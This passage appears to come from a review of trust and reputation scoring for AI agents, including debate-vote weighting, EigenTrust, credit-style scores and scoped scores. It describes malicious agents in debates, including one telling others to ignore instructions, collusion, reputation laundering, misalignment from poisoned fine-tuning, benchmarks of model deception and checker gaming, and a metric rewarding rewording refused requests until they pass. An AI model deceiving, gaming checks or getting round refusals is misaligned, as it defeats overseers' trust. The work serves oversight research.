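| Precision | Few actions that the agent later has to undo | 0.15 |
| Adaptability | Revising a refused request so that the policy permits it | 0.10 |

Each measure starts at 0.5 and drifts back towards 0.5 when the agent is idle, closing at least half the gap every 30 to 60 days by default. The Beta model's forgetting factor leaves an idle agent's score unchanged. Sato allows a weighted average for display but forbids using it alone to change an agent's authority automatically, because an agent that finishes its work but is overconfident needs different treatment from one with the opposite problem.

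The draft also requires 20 sessions before the scores can support a recommendation to give an agent more authority, but 20 sessions can contain very little evidence. In Sato's illustration, a Judgment score of 0.88 after 30 sessions is based on three or four requests for help.

The signatures protect the log from tampering, but they don't show that an action was right. If the policy permits any refund under 50 dollars, an agent that confidently sends 40 dollars to the wrong customers will raise its Self-assessment score. Precision is worse, because it falls when an agent takes back a mistaken refund but not when the agent leaves the mistake alone. Under the default formula, one reversal in 47 actions lowers Precision from 1 to 0.57. (Sato's illustration gives 0.90 for the same record, which doesn't follow from the default.) People can exempt reversals that had an outside cause, but that doesn't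 help an agent that corrects its own error. Adaptability rises when an agent finds a version of a refused request that gets through, but not when the agent stops, even if the owner would want it to stop.

Judgment is closer to what an owner cares about, but it depends heavily on how people respond. An agent that urgently asks for help gets a strongly negative mark if nobody answers in time, and a mildly negative one if a person approves the request within 30 seconds, on the assumption that the question was trivial. The measure detects a failure to ask only when the agent has declared that it was uncertain.

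Olieslagers and colleagues test this better by pairing each situation in which the agent should hold back with a control that differs in one detail, so that going ahead is right. In the runs that called for holding back, Fo took only actions the user had agreed to in 94% of cases, compared with 59% to 75% for three models with only basic instructions. In the control runs, where the user's answer was always yes, the user had to answer Fo 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the basic models. Some of Fo's questions were therefore unnecessary, which a log that counted only well-timed questions would not show.

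Their results also show that an agent can break a rule without doing clear harm. The three basic models committed recorded violations in 163 runs, but when the researchers read every violation, they counted only 76 clear harms. The others were debatable harms, grading errors or faults in the test setup. The researchers found no clear harm among Fo's ten violations, but they work for the company that sells it, so someone independent should repeat the classification. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found many violations that seem merely untidy. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude models, the agent broke an instruction not to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, which need not change the result.

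On balance, Sato's measures reflect tidy conduct more than harm. They may still be useful as warnings, since an agent that suddenly starts undoing a tenth of its actions probably has something wrong with it. Using them to make decisions about authority would require evidence that agents with low scores go on to cause larger losses. The draft doesn't test this and offers only an illustration with invented values.

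### Learning weights without knowing the answers

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds reputations without access to the right answers. It is designed for multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing the others', and then vote. MiniRep weights each model's vote based on its record and its current answer.

For each answer, MiniRep combines agreement with the other participants and the verdict of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. Agreement between copies of the same model counts as one source, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. A separate small neural network checks for signs of an attack, such as text telling the others to ignore their instructions. After the vote, the system updates each participant's long-term and recent averages. The recent average falls faster than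 it rises, and a flagged participant loses most of its influence for at least three tasks. Only the two checking models learn from data, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues hand-set the formulas that turn their outputs into weights. Because the checking models learned from labelled examples, the system needs known answers for training, but not for the questions under debate.

The experiments used ten participants, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and labelling the emotions in a text. There were seven attacks:

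- all the attackers give the same wrong answer, chosen at random;
- they search for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage;
- they offer different arguments for the same wrong conclusion;
- they answer honestly for 30 tasks and then attack on every task;
- they answer honestly for 30 tasks, after which only some of them attack at a time;
- an attacker changes one arithmetic operation in an otherwise honest answer;
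- an attacker changes one boundary value or constant.

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over four mixes of stronger and weaker models. Results for the attacked runs are also averaged over all seven attacks.

| Task | Attack | Equal votes | Beta scores | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | 59.25 | 55.25 | 66.75 |
| Mathematics | Yes | 43.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
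| Programming | No | 79.50 | 76.75 | 77.75 |
| Programming | Yes | 51.75 | 73.87 | 78.15 |
| Emotion labels | No | 18.50 | 21.50 | 21.75 |
| Emotion labels | Yes | 10.71 | 19.59 | 21.16 |

The Beta scores received the same quality estimates as MiniRep, but only after each vote. In mathematics, they scored about 11 points higher than equal voting, and MiniRep scored nearly 8 points higher still. Much of MiniRep's additional gain probably comes from screening the current answer before the vote, which has little to do with reputation. The 7.5-point gain over equal voting when nobody was attacking also suggests this. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not run MiniRep without its trained checkers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of screening from that of reputation.

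MiniRep's advantage was small or absent elsewhere. In programming runs under attack, an older reputation method, EigenTrust, reached 77.92%, about the same as MiniRep. In mathematics with only weaker models, MiniRep reached 35.7% under attack and the Beta scores reached 36.0%, perhaps because agreement is poor evidence when most participants are wrong. MiniRep was much better at protecting the vote than at identifying attackers. Its detector flagged about 35% of the attackers' corrupted answers in mathematics and about 10% in programming, so an assessor couldn't rely on it to decide which agents to exclude from other work.

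The experiments also left out the debate. Every method took a vote over the same stored first answers, so the attackers had no chance to persuade anyone.

### Work that no program can check

In the emotion task, the correct labels for "Thank you. I really appreciate your response" are admiration and gratitude. An agent that answers only "gratitude" gets no credit under the strict measure in the table, though many readers would consider that answer good. Writing is even harder to score. If the office agent drafts a newsletter, no program can determine whether it is good, so the owner has only people's ratings or a judging model's prediction of them.

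One view is that such ratings cannot support a reliability score, because there is no fact for them to be right or wrong about. The correction for checker error needs such a fact. Lee and colleagues assume that human judges agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. They leave modelling real disagreement to future work. Without their assumption, "sensitivity" has no clear meaning, because two careful editors can disagree about whether a rejected draft was good.

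The opposite view is that for this kind of work the rating is the outcome. If the owner hired the agent to please subscribers, their approval is direct evidence that it did its job, just as a correct balance is direct evidence that an agent issued a refund correctly. Lee and colleagues lean this way in practice, since they test their method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose which of two model responses they prefer.

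The second view seems right as long as the score is labeled with its audience. Suppose half of a company's editors like the agent's style and accept every draft, while the other half reject every draft. No editor has a 50% chance of accepting the next draft, but after 1,000 drafts the Beta model gives a mean of 0.50 and a lower bound of 0.47, which looks like a precise measurement of a mediocre writer. Separate scores for the two groups would be near 1 and near 0, and would help an owner who knew which editor would read the next draft.

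Even ratings from the right audience reflect only what that audience notices. Readers may love a newsletter that contains an invented quotation. Checks can catch many problems in writing, such as false quotations, outdated prices and disclosed customer names. An owner can use ratings to choose between two writing agents, but should want evidence from those checks before letting either one publish without review.

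## One global score or a score for each scope

An assessor that counts successes and failures has to decide which ones to count together. The office agent's tickets, code changes and refunds could all count toward one global score, or each kind of work could have its own. Early reputation systems mostly gave each participant a single score, and EigenTrust is the best known of these systems.

### How EigenTrust computes a global score

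Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, where people download from each other's computers, called peers. Each peer rates its downloads as good or bad, and the algorithm turns these ratings into one score per peer:

1. Each peer subtracts the bad downloads it had from another peer from the good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
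2. It divides these results by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. This stops a peer from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. A peer's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own score. As the scores depend on each other, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.
4. In every round, a fixed share of the total goes to a few pre-trusted peers, such as those that the network's designers run.

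With a as that fixed share, the rule for each round is

new score = (1 − a) × sum of (rater's score × rating) + a × the peer's share of the pre-trust

Take three peers with these invented records:

| Rater | Downloads from A | Downloads from B | Downloads from C | Ratings after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 good, 1 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | B 0.8, C 0.2 |
| B | 6 good | – | 1 good, 4 bad | A 1 |
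| C | 4 good | 4 good | – | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

This example leaves out the pre-trusted peers for now and starts everyone at 1/3. In the first round, A gets 1/3 × 1 from B and 1/3 × 0.5 from C, for a total of 0.5. B gets 0.433 and C gets 0.067. After more rounds, the scores settle at 0.476 for A, 0.429 for B and 0.095 for C.

Pre-trusted peers are meant to counter collusion. Suppose B and C start giving all their ratings to each other, while A still rates them 0.8 and 0.2. Nobody rates A any more, so its score drops to zero and B and C hold all the trust. If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, A's score recovers, but only to 0.2, because A still rates the colluders positively. If A had received only bad files from them, its ratings would default to the pre-trusted peers, here just A, and the colluders' scores would shrink to zero. Pre-trusted peers therefore protect the network only if honest peers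 don't rate the colluders positively.

In the simulations, good peers also passed on fake files 5% of the time by mistake. When 40% of the peers were malicious and colluding, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Malicious peers had more success when they behaved well some of the time. They did the most damage when they served good files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake.

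Teams that used "spies" were even more efficient. The spies served only good files and used the reputation this earned them to vouch for partners that served only fakes. For about 500 good uploads, the team got around 5,000 fake files downloaded, compared with 2,500 for peers that mixed good and fake files themselves. This worked because EigenTrust assumes that a peer that serves good files also rates other peers honestly. Serving files and rating peers are different kinds of work, so even this simple network had more than one scope.

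EigenTrust scores also have no absolute meaning. They always add up to 1, so the average score among 100 peers is 0.01 whether all of them are excellent or all are terrible. The ratings also don't distinguish a peer with a bad record from a stranger. B's rating of C is zero, as it would be if they had never met. Kamvar and colleagues accepted both drawbacks partly because dividing the ratings this way avoids rescaling every score in each round, which would be impractical in a large network. The drawbacks are more serious when an owner is deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds, because the owner needs to know how often the agent gets refunds right.

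Even as a ranking, a global score can exaggerate small differences. Kamvar and colleagues ran a test with 20 good peers and no malicious ones, in which every peer downloaded from the highest-scoring source available. One peer kept accumulating requests and reputation, and it was a different peer each time they ran the test. They fixed this by choosing sources at random in proportion to their scores and reserving 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero.

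### A credit score for AI agents

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a global score for AI agents, similar to a credit score. AGTP is a proposed protocol for traffic between agents. Like Sato's, the specification, often called AGTP-TRUST, is an individual draft submitted to the IETF. A trust provider, possibly an existing credit bureau such as Experian or Equifax, would compute a score between 0 and 1, sign it and attach it to the agent's identity document. The draft specifies the score's format but lets the provider choose the formula.

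The provider may break the score down into dimensions. These are the five that the draft defines, with the values from its example:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | How well the provider can verify the agent's identity and origin | 0.95 |
| Attestation | Technical evidence about the agent's execution | 0.80 |
| Behavioural history | Proper requests for help, breaches of limits, rejected delegations, time in service | 0.70 |
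| Peer reputation | Reports from other agents and authorities | no value yet |
| Compliance | Recent compliance with policy and cooperation with audits | 0.85 |
| Overall score | Whatever combination the provider chooses | 0.78 |

The dimensions separate kinds of evidence rather than kinds of work, so an agent that handles tickets well but refunds badly would have a single behavioural history. A provider may add its own dimensions, such as one for refunds, but the draft doesn't require this. The overall score is also authoritative unless the recipient applies its own weighting.

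The Hood draft recommends a score no more than 24 hours old for reading data and no more than 30 seconds old for a purchase. But even a score that recent is little help with a purchase if the agent earned it by reading documents.

A single number summarizes a borrower's credit better than it summarizes an agent's record, because lenders mostly want to know whether the borrower will repay. The draft's format also has no field for uncertainty. In an earlier version, Hood recommends giving new agents a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so a recipient who sees 0.5 can't tell whether the agent is untested or has a long, mixed record.

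### The argument for scoped scores

The argument for scoped scores assumes that an agent's competence varies by task. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, found such variation among 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Phone tasks, payments and music each had a different best agent. Choosing a specialist for each app gave a small gain over always using the best agent overall. The agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may vary more or less by task.

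The next premise is that the most common task dominates a pooled score. The office agent's pooled mean is 529/555, or 0.953, and nine tenths of the evidence behind it comes from tickets. If the agent got its next 20 refunds wrong, its refund mean would fall from 0.80 to 0.16, but its pooled mean would fall only to 0.92.

The argument also depends on decisions being about particular tasks. This is usually true of permissions, where the owner is deciding about, say, refunds rather than everything the agent does. It is less true when a company wants to hire an agent for the whole office. If the future mix of work is similar to the past mix and every mistake does about the same harm, the pooled rate is the right basis for predicting the total number of mistakes.

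Even if all three premises hold, the scoped score may be further from the truth than the pooled one. Suppose the agent's real reliability on refunds is 0.90. The pooled share of 95.5% is then too high by about 0.055. The share correct among n refunds has a typical error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n)

which is larger than 0.055 until the owner has seen about 30 refunds. Until then, the pooled share is usually the better guess. If the real reliability is 0.70, the refund record becomes the better guess after only about four refunds. The owner can't tell which of these situations applies without collecting more refunds.

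The scoped score is useful from the start as a warning, because its 5% lower bound for refunds is 0.47, compared with about 0.94 for the pooled score. The pooled figure would be appropriate only if refunds were just like the rest of the agent's work, and nobody has shown that they are. For the office agent, then, the argument holds in a limited form. The pooled score doesn't justify letting the agent issue refunds alone, but the refund score isn't good enough yet to justify it either.

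### The case for a global score

A marketplace with 200 agents and 20 kinds of work would need 4,000 scoped scores, many of them based on a few tasks or none. A global score uses all of an agent's data and may lose little by combining it. In simulations, Xia and Wang found that a single score per agent was enough when the agents had similar strengths. They say they had once tried to show that scores for each skill are always better, but the claim did not hold up under scrutiny.

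A single number also makes agents easy to compare. With separate scores, if one agent is better at tickets and another at refunds, a buyer who wants both has to decide how much each matters. With a global score, the provider has already made that decision, though perhaps not as the buyer would have.

Scoped scores also let a vendor advertise only the best one. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its work right in each of 20 scopes and has done ten tasks in each. There is about a 90% chance that at least one scope has a perfect record, which gives a Beta mean of 0.92. An assessor can largely prevent this selection by choosing the scope from the task before looking at any scores. Global scores are open to selection too, since a vendor can raise one by having the agent do thousands of easy tickets.

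The argument from dishonesty is harder to answer. If the office agent had faked a test result, the owner would have good reason to worry about refunds too, even if the refund record was clean and the agent had in fact cheated only on code. Much of an assessor's evidence comes from agents' reports on their own work, so one false report is a reason to recheck the others.

### Sharing integrity violations across scopes

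One compromise is to score competence separately in each scope but keep a single record of integrity violations across all scopes. The office agent's failed code changes would then affect only its code score. A faked test result would go into the shared record, which the owner would check before giving the agent any permission.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that fails and admits it as to one that fails and claims success. Success counts don't capture this difference, so the assessor has to record false claims separately.

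How much a violation in one scope should matter in another depends on how often dishonesty carries over. Suppose one agent in ten is dishonest about code, and a reviewer flags 20% of the dishonest agents' changes and, by mistake, 1% of the honest agents' changes. By Bayes' rule, a flag on one change raises the probability that its agent is dishonest about code from 10% to 69%. If half of the agents that are dishonest about code are also dishonest about refunds, the flag raises the probability of dishonesty about refunds from 5% to about 34%, leaving aside agents that are dishonest only about refunds. If only a tenth are, it raises that probability from 1% to about 7%. The owner would probably withdraw the refund permission at 34%, but might only check more refunds at 7%.

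Bad conduct in language models can spread well beyond the task where it began. Betley and others reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the same problem can stay hidden in most contexts. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked it general questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when told to format its answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

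In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The bad behaviour spread from recipes to general advice, but only in conversations that resembled the poisoned examples.

This suggests that assessors should treat good and bad evidence differently. A violation in code is a reason to check the agent's refunds more closely, but thousands of honestly handled tickets are weak evidence that it is honest about code. These experiments don't supply the missing number in the refund example, because Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave and mostly measured their answers to a few questions, rather than studying an ordinary agent handling refunds.

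Tests of unmodified models also suggest that conduct depends on the task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software work, without offering rewards or applying pressure. GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of the tasks testing active deception and 44.17% of those testing passive deception, so its record on the active tasks would have been a poor guide to its conduct on the passive ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had low rates on both, at 3.33% and zero. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching coding agents that game the checker, every model gamed it far more often on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these, compared with 145 unambiguous ones.

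An agent's behavior may depend as much on the circumstances as on the kind of work. *DecepEval* (2026) gives agents two versions of the same task, one neutral and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. Before letting an agent issue refunds, an owner could test it the same way, for example with an ordinary refund request and then the same request with a manager demanding that the agent close the case within a minute.

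The evidence supports a shared record that triggers a review rather than automatically lowering every score by a fixed amount. Olieslagers and colleagues found that many recorded violations do no clear harm. If every minor violation counted against an agent in every scope, few agents would keep any permissions, so it makes more sense to share only serious violations that a person has confirmed, such as a faked result, a deleted log or a deliberate attempt to get around a refusal.

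### Separate records in REGRET, FIRE and AgentReputation

Researchers divided reputation into parts long before language-model agents existed. In REGRET, which Sabater and Sierra published in 2001, an agent rates aspects of a deal separately, such as price, quality and delivery date, then combines the ratings with weights that suit its needs. FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in 2006, also attaches each rating to a particular aspect. It draws on direct evidence, witness reports, known relationships between agents, and references supplied by the rated agent. An agent will naturally supply its best references, just as a vendor will advertise its best scope. Both models mainly separate aspects of a service, so a buyer could use them to learn that a seller is reliable but slow. Separating scores by kind of work is different, though an assessor can do both.

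*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace in which each software agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, such as debugging or security audits. A card shows the agent's success rate, how recent the evidence is and how rigorously the work was checked. The framework ranks checks by how informative they are and how hard they are to manipulate. Automated tests rank above static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, and below expert review that actively looks for ways to break the code.

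They illustrate the idea with an invented contest for a security audit of a blockchain program that controls 10 million dollars:

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 500 tasks, 92% correct, checked by automated tests | 50 tasks, 88% correct |
| Security audits | 10 tasks, checked by automated scanners | 30 tasks, 85% correct, checked by experts |

α would probably have the higher global score, because it has done far more work with a higher success rate. AgentReputation ignores α's debugging card and ranks β higher, because β has more security audits and they were verified by stronger checks. It might still accept α if α put up a larger deposit, which α would lose for poor work.

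β seems the better choice of the two candidates, but it may still not be good enough. It was correct in 85% of its 30 audits, which gives a Beta mean of 0.83 and a lower bound of about 0.71. If "correct" means finding the serious flaws, the owner of a program that controls $10 million should probably want a second auditor.

Chishti and colleagues want to weight each result by the strength of its check, but the ranking of checks gives only an order. It puts expert review above automated tests without showing whether one expert review is worth two tests or fifty. They list this as an open question. The correction for checker error is one possible solution because it uses measured error rates instead of a rank, but someone would first have to measure those rates for each kind of work.

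The design is also unclear about dishonesty. Each result has a field for later disputes, reversals and penalties, and in the example a violation during a security audit counts against the agent's security card. Chishti and colleagues don't explain whether the violation would also appear on the debugging card. If it didn't, an agent could invent audit findings and still look honest to anyone hiring it for debugging.

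Chishti and colleagues haven't run an experiment to test whether AgentReputation's cards lead to better choices than a global score. Their contest can't answer that question because they invented both records.

### How finely to divide the work

Scoped scores require someone to decide where one scope ends and the next begins. Refunds could be one scope, or the owner could divide them by amount, payment method, country and reason. Each division makes the cases in a scope more alike but leaves fewer of them.

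Scoring each scope separately takes more evidence. With a uniform prior, an owner who requires a 5% lower bound of 0.95 on the agent's success rate needs at least 58 refunds without a mistake. Dividing refunds by three payment methods and two sizes makes six scopes, which together would need at least 348 refunds without a mistake. At a few refunds a week, the owner would still be approving them by hand years later.

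The benefit of splitting a score depends on whether the agent's reliability really differs between the parts. In the earlier ticket example, the agent got 98% of English tickets right but only 78% of tickets in other languages. That gap is far too large to be luck, so separate scores are worth having. Splitting the score by day of the week would probably just produce seven noisier estimates of the same reliability.

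Small scopes also make lucky agents look like specialists. When Xia and Wang divided the AppWorld tasks into three levels of difficulty, choosing a specialist for each app appeared to help more at every level than it had with the levels pooled. They argue that pooling had hidden some of the agents' specialisation. But the division also reduced the average number of tasks per agent and app from 24 to between 9 and 12, and they measured the gain on the same results they used to pick the specialists. With fewer tasks, a lucky agent is more likely to score highest, so chance may account for part of the increase.

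Differences in stakes don't always require separate records, since the owner can demand a higher score for larger refunds. But large refunds may attract more fraud, which would make them harder to judge and make the agent's record on small refunds weaker evidence of how well it will handle large ones.

Whoever defines the scopes should do so before looking at the results, because almost any record contains a narrow set of cases where the agent looks excellent. An owner might start with one scope for each permission under consideration, and split a scope only when there is a plausible reason for the agent to fail more often in one part of it and enough cases to check whether it does.

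## Using evidence from one scope in another

An owner who scores refunds separately and wants a 5% lower bound of 0.95 has to wait for at least 58 correct refunds. An assessor can shorten the wait by borrowing, which means using the agent's record in one scope to estimate its reliability in another. Researchers studying online markets had this idea long before language-model agents existed. *ReputationPro* (2013) describes an earlier model that calculated trust in a new kind of transaction as a weighted sum of the trust values for several reference kinds.

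At least one vendor now combines evidence across scopes for AI agents. MolTrust's *The Problem With Single-Vertical Trust* describes a score from 0 to 100 with a bonus for agents verified in several fields, such as shopping and travel, on the view that breadth signals legitimacy. Breadth may be a fair sign of honesty, but being verified for shopping and travel doesn't show that an agent can handle refunds.

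### Trading variance for bias

The office agent's three refunds give an unbiased estimate of its refund reliability, but a very noisy one. Its overall success rate of 95.5% is much less noisy, but it is mostly about tickets. Shrinkage combines the two by pulling the scope's own result towards the shared average, and it pulls harder when the scope has less data. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the standard weight:

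weight on the scope's own result = V ÷ (V + D)

V is the variance of true reliability around the shared average, and D is the variance in the scope's own result due to chance. The shared average gets the rest of the weight.

Suppose refund reliability typically differs from an agent's overall rate by 0.1, so V is 0.01. For an agent that gets about 90% of refunds right, three refunds give a D of 0.09 ÷ 3 = 0.03. The refund record then gets a weight of 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.955 = 0.97. After 30 refunds, the refund record's weight would be 0.77. With three refunds, the typical error is 0.17 for the refund record alone, 0.10 for the overall rate alone and 0.09 for the combination.

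The combined estimate is more accurate but biased. If the agent's true refund reliability is 0.70, the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the refund record alone. But it is always too high. Even if all three refunds had gone wrong, the estimate would be 0.72. An owner deciding whether to stop checking refunds should worry more about an estimate that always errs towards trust than about one that errs in both directions.

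Kawano and colleagues tested shrinkage on 34 types of benchmark question, using one language model and about 27 graded answers per type. Estimates based only on each type's own answers had a typical error of 0.082. Shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 0.059 when the method also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which types belonged to the same benchmark. This suggests that knowing how well other agents handle refunds may help the owner more than another thousand of this agent's tickets.

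An assessor can also share information between scopes about the grading rather than about the agent's success. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses the fact that different tasks often have the same automatic scorer and human labelling process. Its margins of error remain valid even if the tasks have little in common.

### A weighted mean over scopes

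Xia and Wang's study of conditional trust, whose results on specialists came up in the previous section, uses a simpler rule. Each attempt in the target scope counts fully, and each attempt in another scope counts at a coupling strength between 0 and 1:

score = sum of (coupling × successes) ÷ sum of (coupling × attempts)

A coupling of 0 gives separate scores, and a coupling of 1 between all scopes gives a global score. If the owner couples refunds to tickets at 0.1 and leaves out the code changes, the office agent's refund score is

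(3 + 0.1 × 480) ÷ (3 + 0.1 × 500) = 51 ÷ 53 = 0.96

The agent has still completed only three refunds. Even with a coupling of 0.1, 500 tickets count as much as 50 refunds, outweighing the three actual refunds by almost 17 to 1. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine data from an old trial with data from a new one. One reason for discounting the old data, given in *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, is that a very large old data set could otherwise overwhelm a smaller current one. A fixed discount can't prevent that if the old data set keeps growing.

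### When borrowing helps in simulation

Xia and Wang measure the quality of a score by its regret, the drop in success rate from following the score instead of always choosing the best agent. If the best refund agent succeeds 95% of the time and the agent with the highest score succeeds 80% of the time, the regret is 0.15.

They describe a pool of agents with three statistics:

- Heterogeneity (H) measures how different the agents' success rates are. For two agents, it is the square root of the average squared difference across scopes, and H is the mean over all pairs.
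- Evidence (N) is the average number of attempts per agent in each scope.
- Correlation (C) measures whether the agents that do well in one scope also do well in another.

H doesn't distinguish specialists from agents that are better or worse at everything. If one agent succeeds at a rate of 0.9 on tickets and 0.5 on refunds, and another at 0.5 on tickets and 0.9 on refunds, H is 0.4. H is also 0.4 if one agent scores 0.9 on both tasks and the other scores 0.5 on both, although a global score would rank this second pair correctly on both tasks.

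Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills in two groups, with an adjustable correlation between the skills in each group. They ran 500 trials for each setting. Borrowing helped most when the agents differed a lot, the skills within a group were correlated and each agent had made only a few attempts. With an H of 0.6 and one attempt per agent and skill, regret was 0.107 with borrowing, compared with 0.176 for separate scores.

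When the skills in a group were unrelated, borrowing evidence between them at a fixed strength increased regret by 0.018. Xia and Wang avoided this with adaptive coupling, which multiplies the coupling strength by the measured correlation between two skills and borrows nothing if that correlation is zero or negative.

In another simulation, a coupling of 0.1 reduced regret from 0.160 to 0.109, and stronger coupling brought almost no further gain. This may be partly because, with so little evidence, borrowing mostly breaks ties. If every agent has tried refunds once, several will have a perfect record, and a tenth of a ticket's worth of evidence from another scope is enough to choose between them. A coupling of 0.9 would often lead to the same choice.

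### Fourteen agents on AppWorld

To find out whether real pools look like the favourable simulations, Xia and Wang took published results for 14 agents on AppWorld and assigned each task to its main app. They ran no models themselves. Their test, the Conditional Information Value Test, works on existing logs and compares three ways of assigning tasks:

| How to choose the agent | Average score | Tasks fully solved |
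|---|---|---|
| Always use the best agent overall | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Use the best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Use the best agent for each task, known only afterwards | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The last row is a ceiling that no real assessor could reach. A pool passes if the ceiling is at least 0.05 above the best overall agent, choosing by app gains at least 0.03, and no single agent is best at every app. Xia and Wang chose these cut-offs as practical thresholds, so passing doesn't mean that a gain is statistically significant. The AppWorld pool passed, with a gain of 0.041. They repeated the test at each level of difficulty and on AppWorld's harder "challenge" set:

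| Tasks | H | N | C | Gain from choosing by app | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal set | 0.22 | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 | Pass |
| Normal set, difficulty 1 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 | Pass |
| Normal set, difficulty 2 | 0.29 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 | Pass |
| Normal set, difficulty 3 | 0.22 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 | Pass |
| Challenge set | 0.24 | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 | Fail |

They conclude that correlation between apps determines the size of the gain, since the gain is smaller where C is higher. But N also rises with C in most of the table, and small samples alone would produce much the same pattern, because they inflate the gain through luck and lower C by hiding real correlations.

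Luck could account for much of the main result too. Suppose four agents were equally good at all seven apps and each solved half the tasks. With 24 independent tasks per app, choosing the top scorer for each app would appear to solve about 6 percentage points more tasks than choosing the top scorer overall, slightly more than the 5.4 points in the study. The effect of luck in the study may be smaller, since the agents attempted the same tasks and tended to find the same ones hard. A fairer test would use half of the tasks to choose the specialists and the other half to measure the gain.

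Even 24 attempts per app overstates the evidence. According to *HyperAgent* (2026), which also uses AppWorld, the benchmark's 168 normal tasks are 56 scenarios in three variants each, so an app has only about eight scenarios on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073. The understatement is probably smaller for AppWorld, because its variants differ more than repeated runs of one task.

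The AppWorld gain is also evidence for scoped scores rather than for borrowing evidence between scopes. Every agent had tried every app about 24 times, so choosing an agent for each app required no borrowed evidence, and Xia and Wang acknowledge that borrowing had little left to improve. The claim that borrowing itself helps therefore rests on their simulations.

These results from 2024-era models may also be out of date. On the results page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, agents using an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo pass 18% of tasks, and those using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o pass 47%. Agents using the later models GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-14B pass 62% and 73%. Xia and Wang predict that choosing by skill will become more valuable as markets fill with specialised agents. It could also become less valuable as general agents improve, since specialists can add at most five points if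 the best general agent reaches 95%.

More recent work gives some reason to doubt that skill carries over easily. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gives phone-operating agents the same goal in different apps, such as setting a 6 p.m. alarm in several clock apps, and finds that they often fail to generalise. Success with tickets may be even weaker evidence of success with refunds, because the tasks themselves differ.

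### One cheap success is enough

Using evidence from one scope in another makes reputation laundering possible. An agent can build a good record in a scope where that is easy, then use it to gain trust in a scope where it has not earned any. *TrustFlow* (2026), which gives agents a separate reputation for each topic, lists this among the attacks malicious agents may attempt. Xia and Wang measured how easily it works against their own estimator.

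Suppose a new agent has sorted one ticket correctly and has never attempted a refund. With a coupling of 0.1, its refund score is

(0 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ (0 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

The office agent has three correct refunds and 480 correct tickets but scores only 0.96. A program that sends refunds to the highest scorer would choose the newcomer.

The coupling strength and the number of tickets both cancel, because each appears in the numerator and the denominator. An agent with no attempts in the target scope is therefore scored at its success rate in the other scope, whether it has one success there or a million and whether the coupling is 0.9 or 0.001. An assessor who makes the coupling very weak as a precaution gains no protection against such an agent.

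In the main test on AppWorld, an attacker with perfect results in a note-taking app tried to attract phone tasks, at which it was useless. Xia and Wang chose a pair of apps for which their test recommended scoped scores, with a gain of 0.19. Honest agents' success rates in the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing evidence between them seemed reasonable. The attack raised regret on phone tasks from 0 to 0.94, and one successful note task raised it as much as 24 did.

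The attack also works for an agent that drops a bad record by taking a new identity, and for one that splits its note tasks among several identities. It failed for an agent that had also attempted phone tasks, because its phone failures counted at full weight and pulled its score down.

The regret of 0.94 is high partly because the attacker fails every phone task and the program sends all of them to the top scorer. A program that spread the work, as EigenTrust does by choosing sources at random in proportion to their scores, would have fewer failed tasks before someone noticed the attacker. An attacker that failed only some phone tasks would also do less damage, but would be harder to notice.

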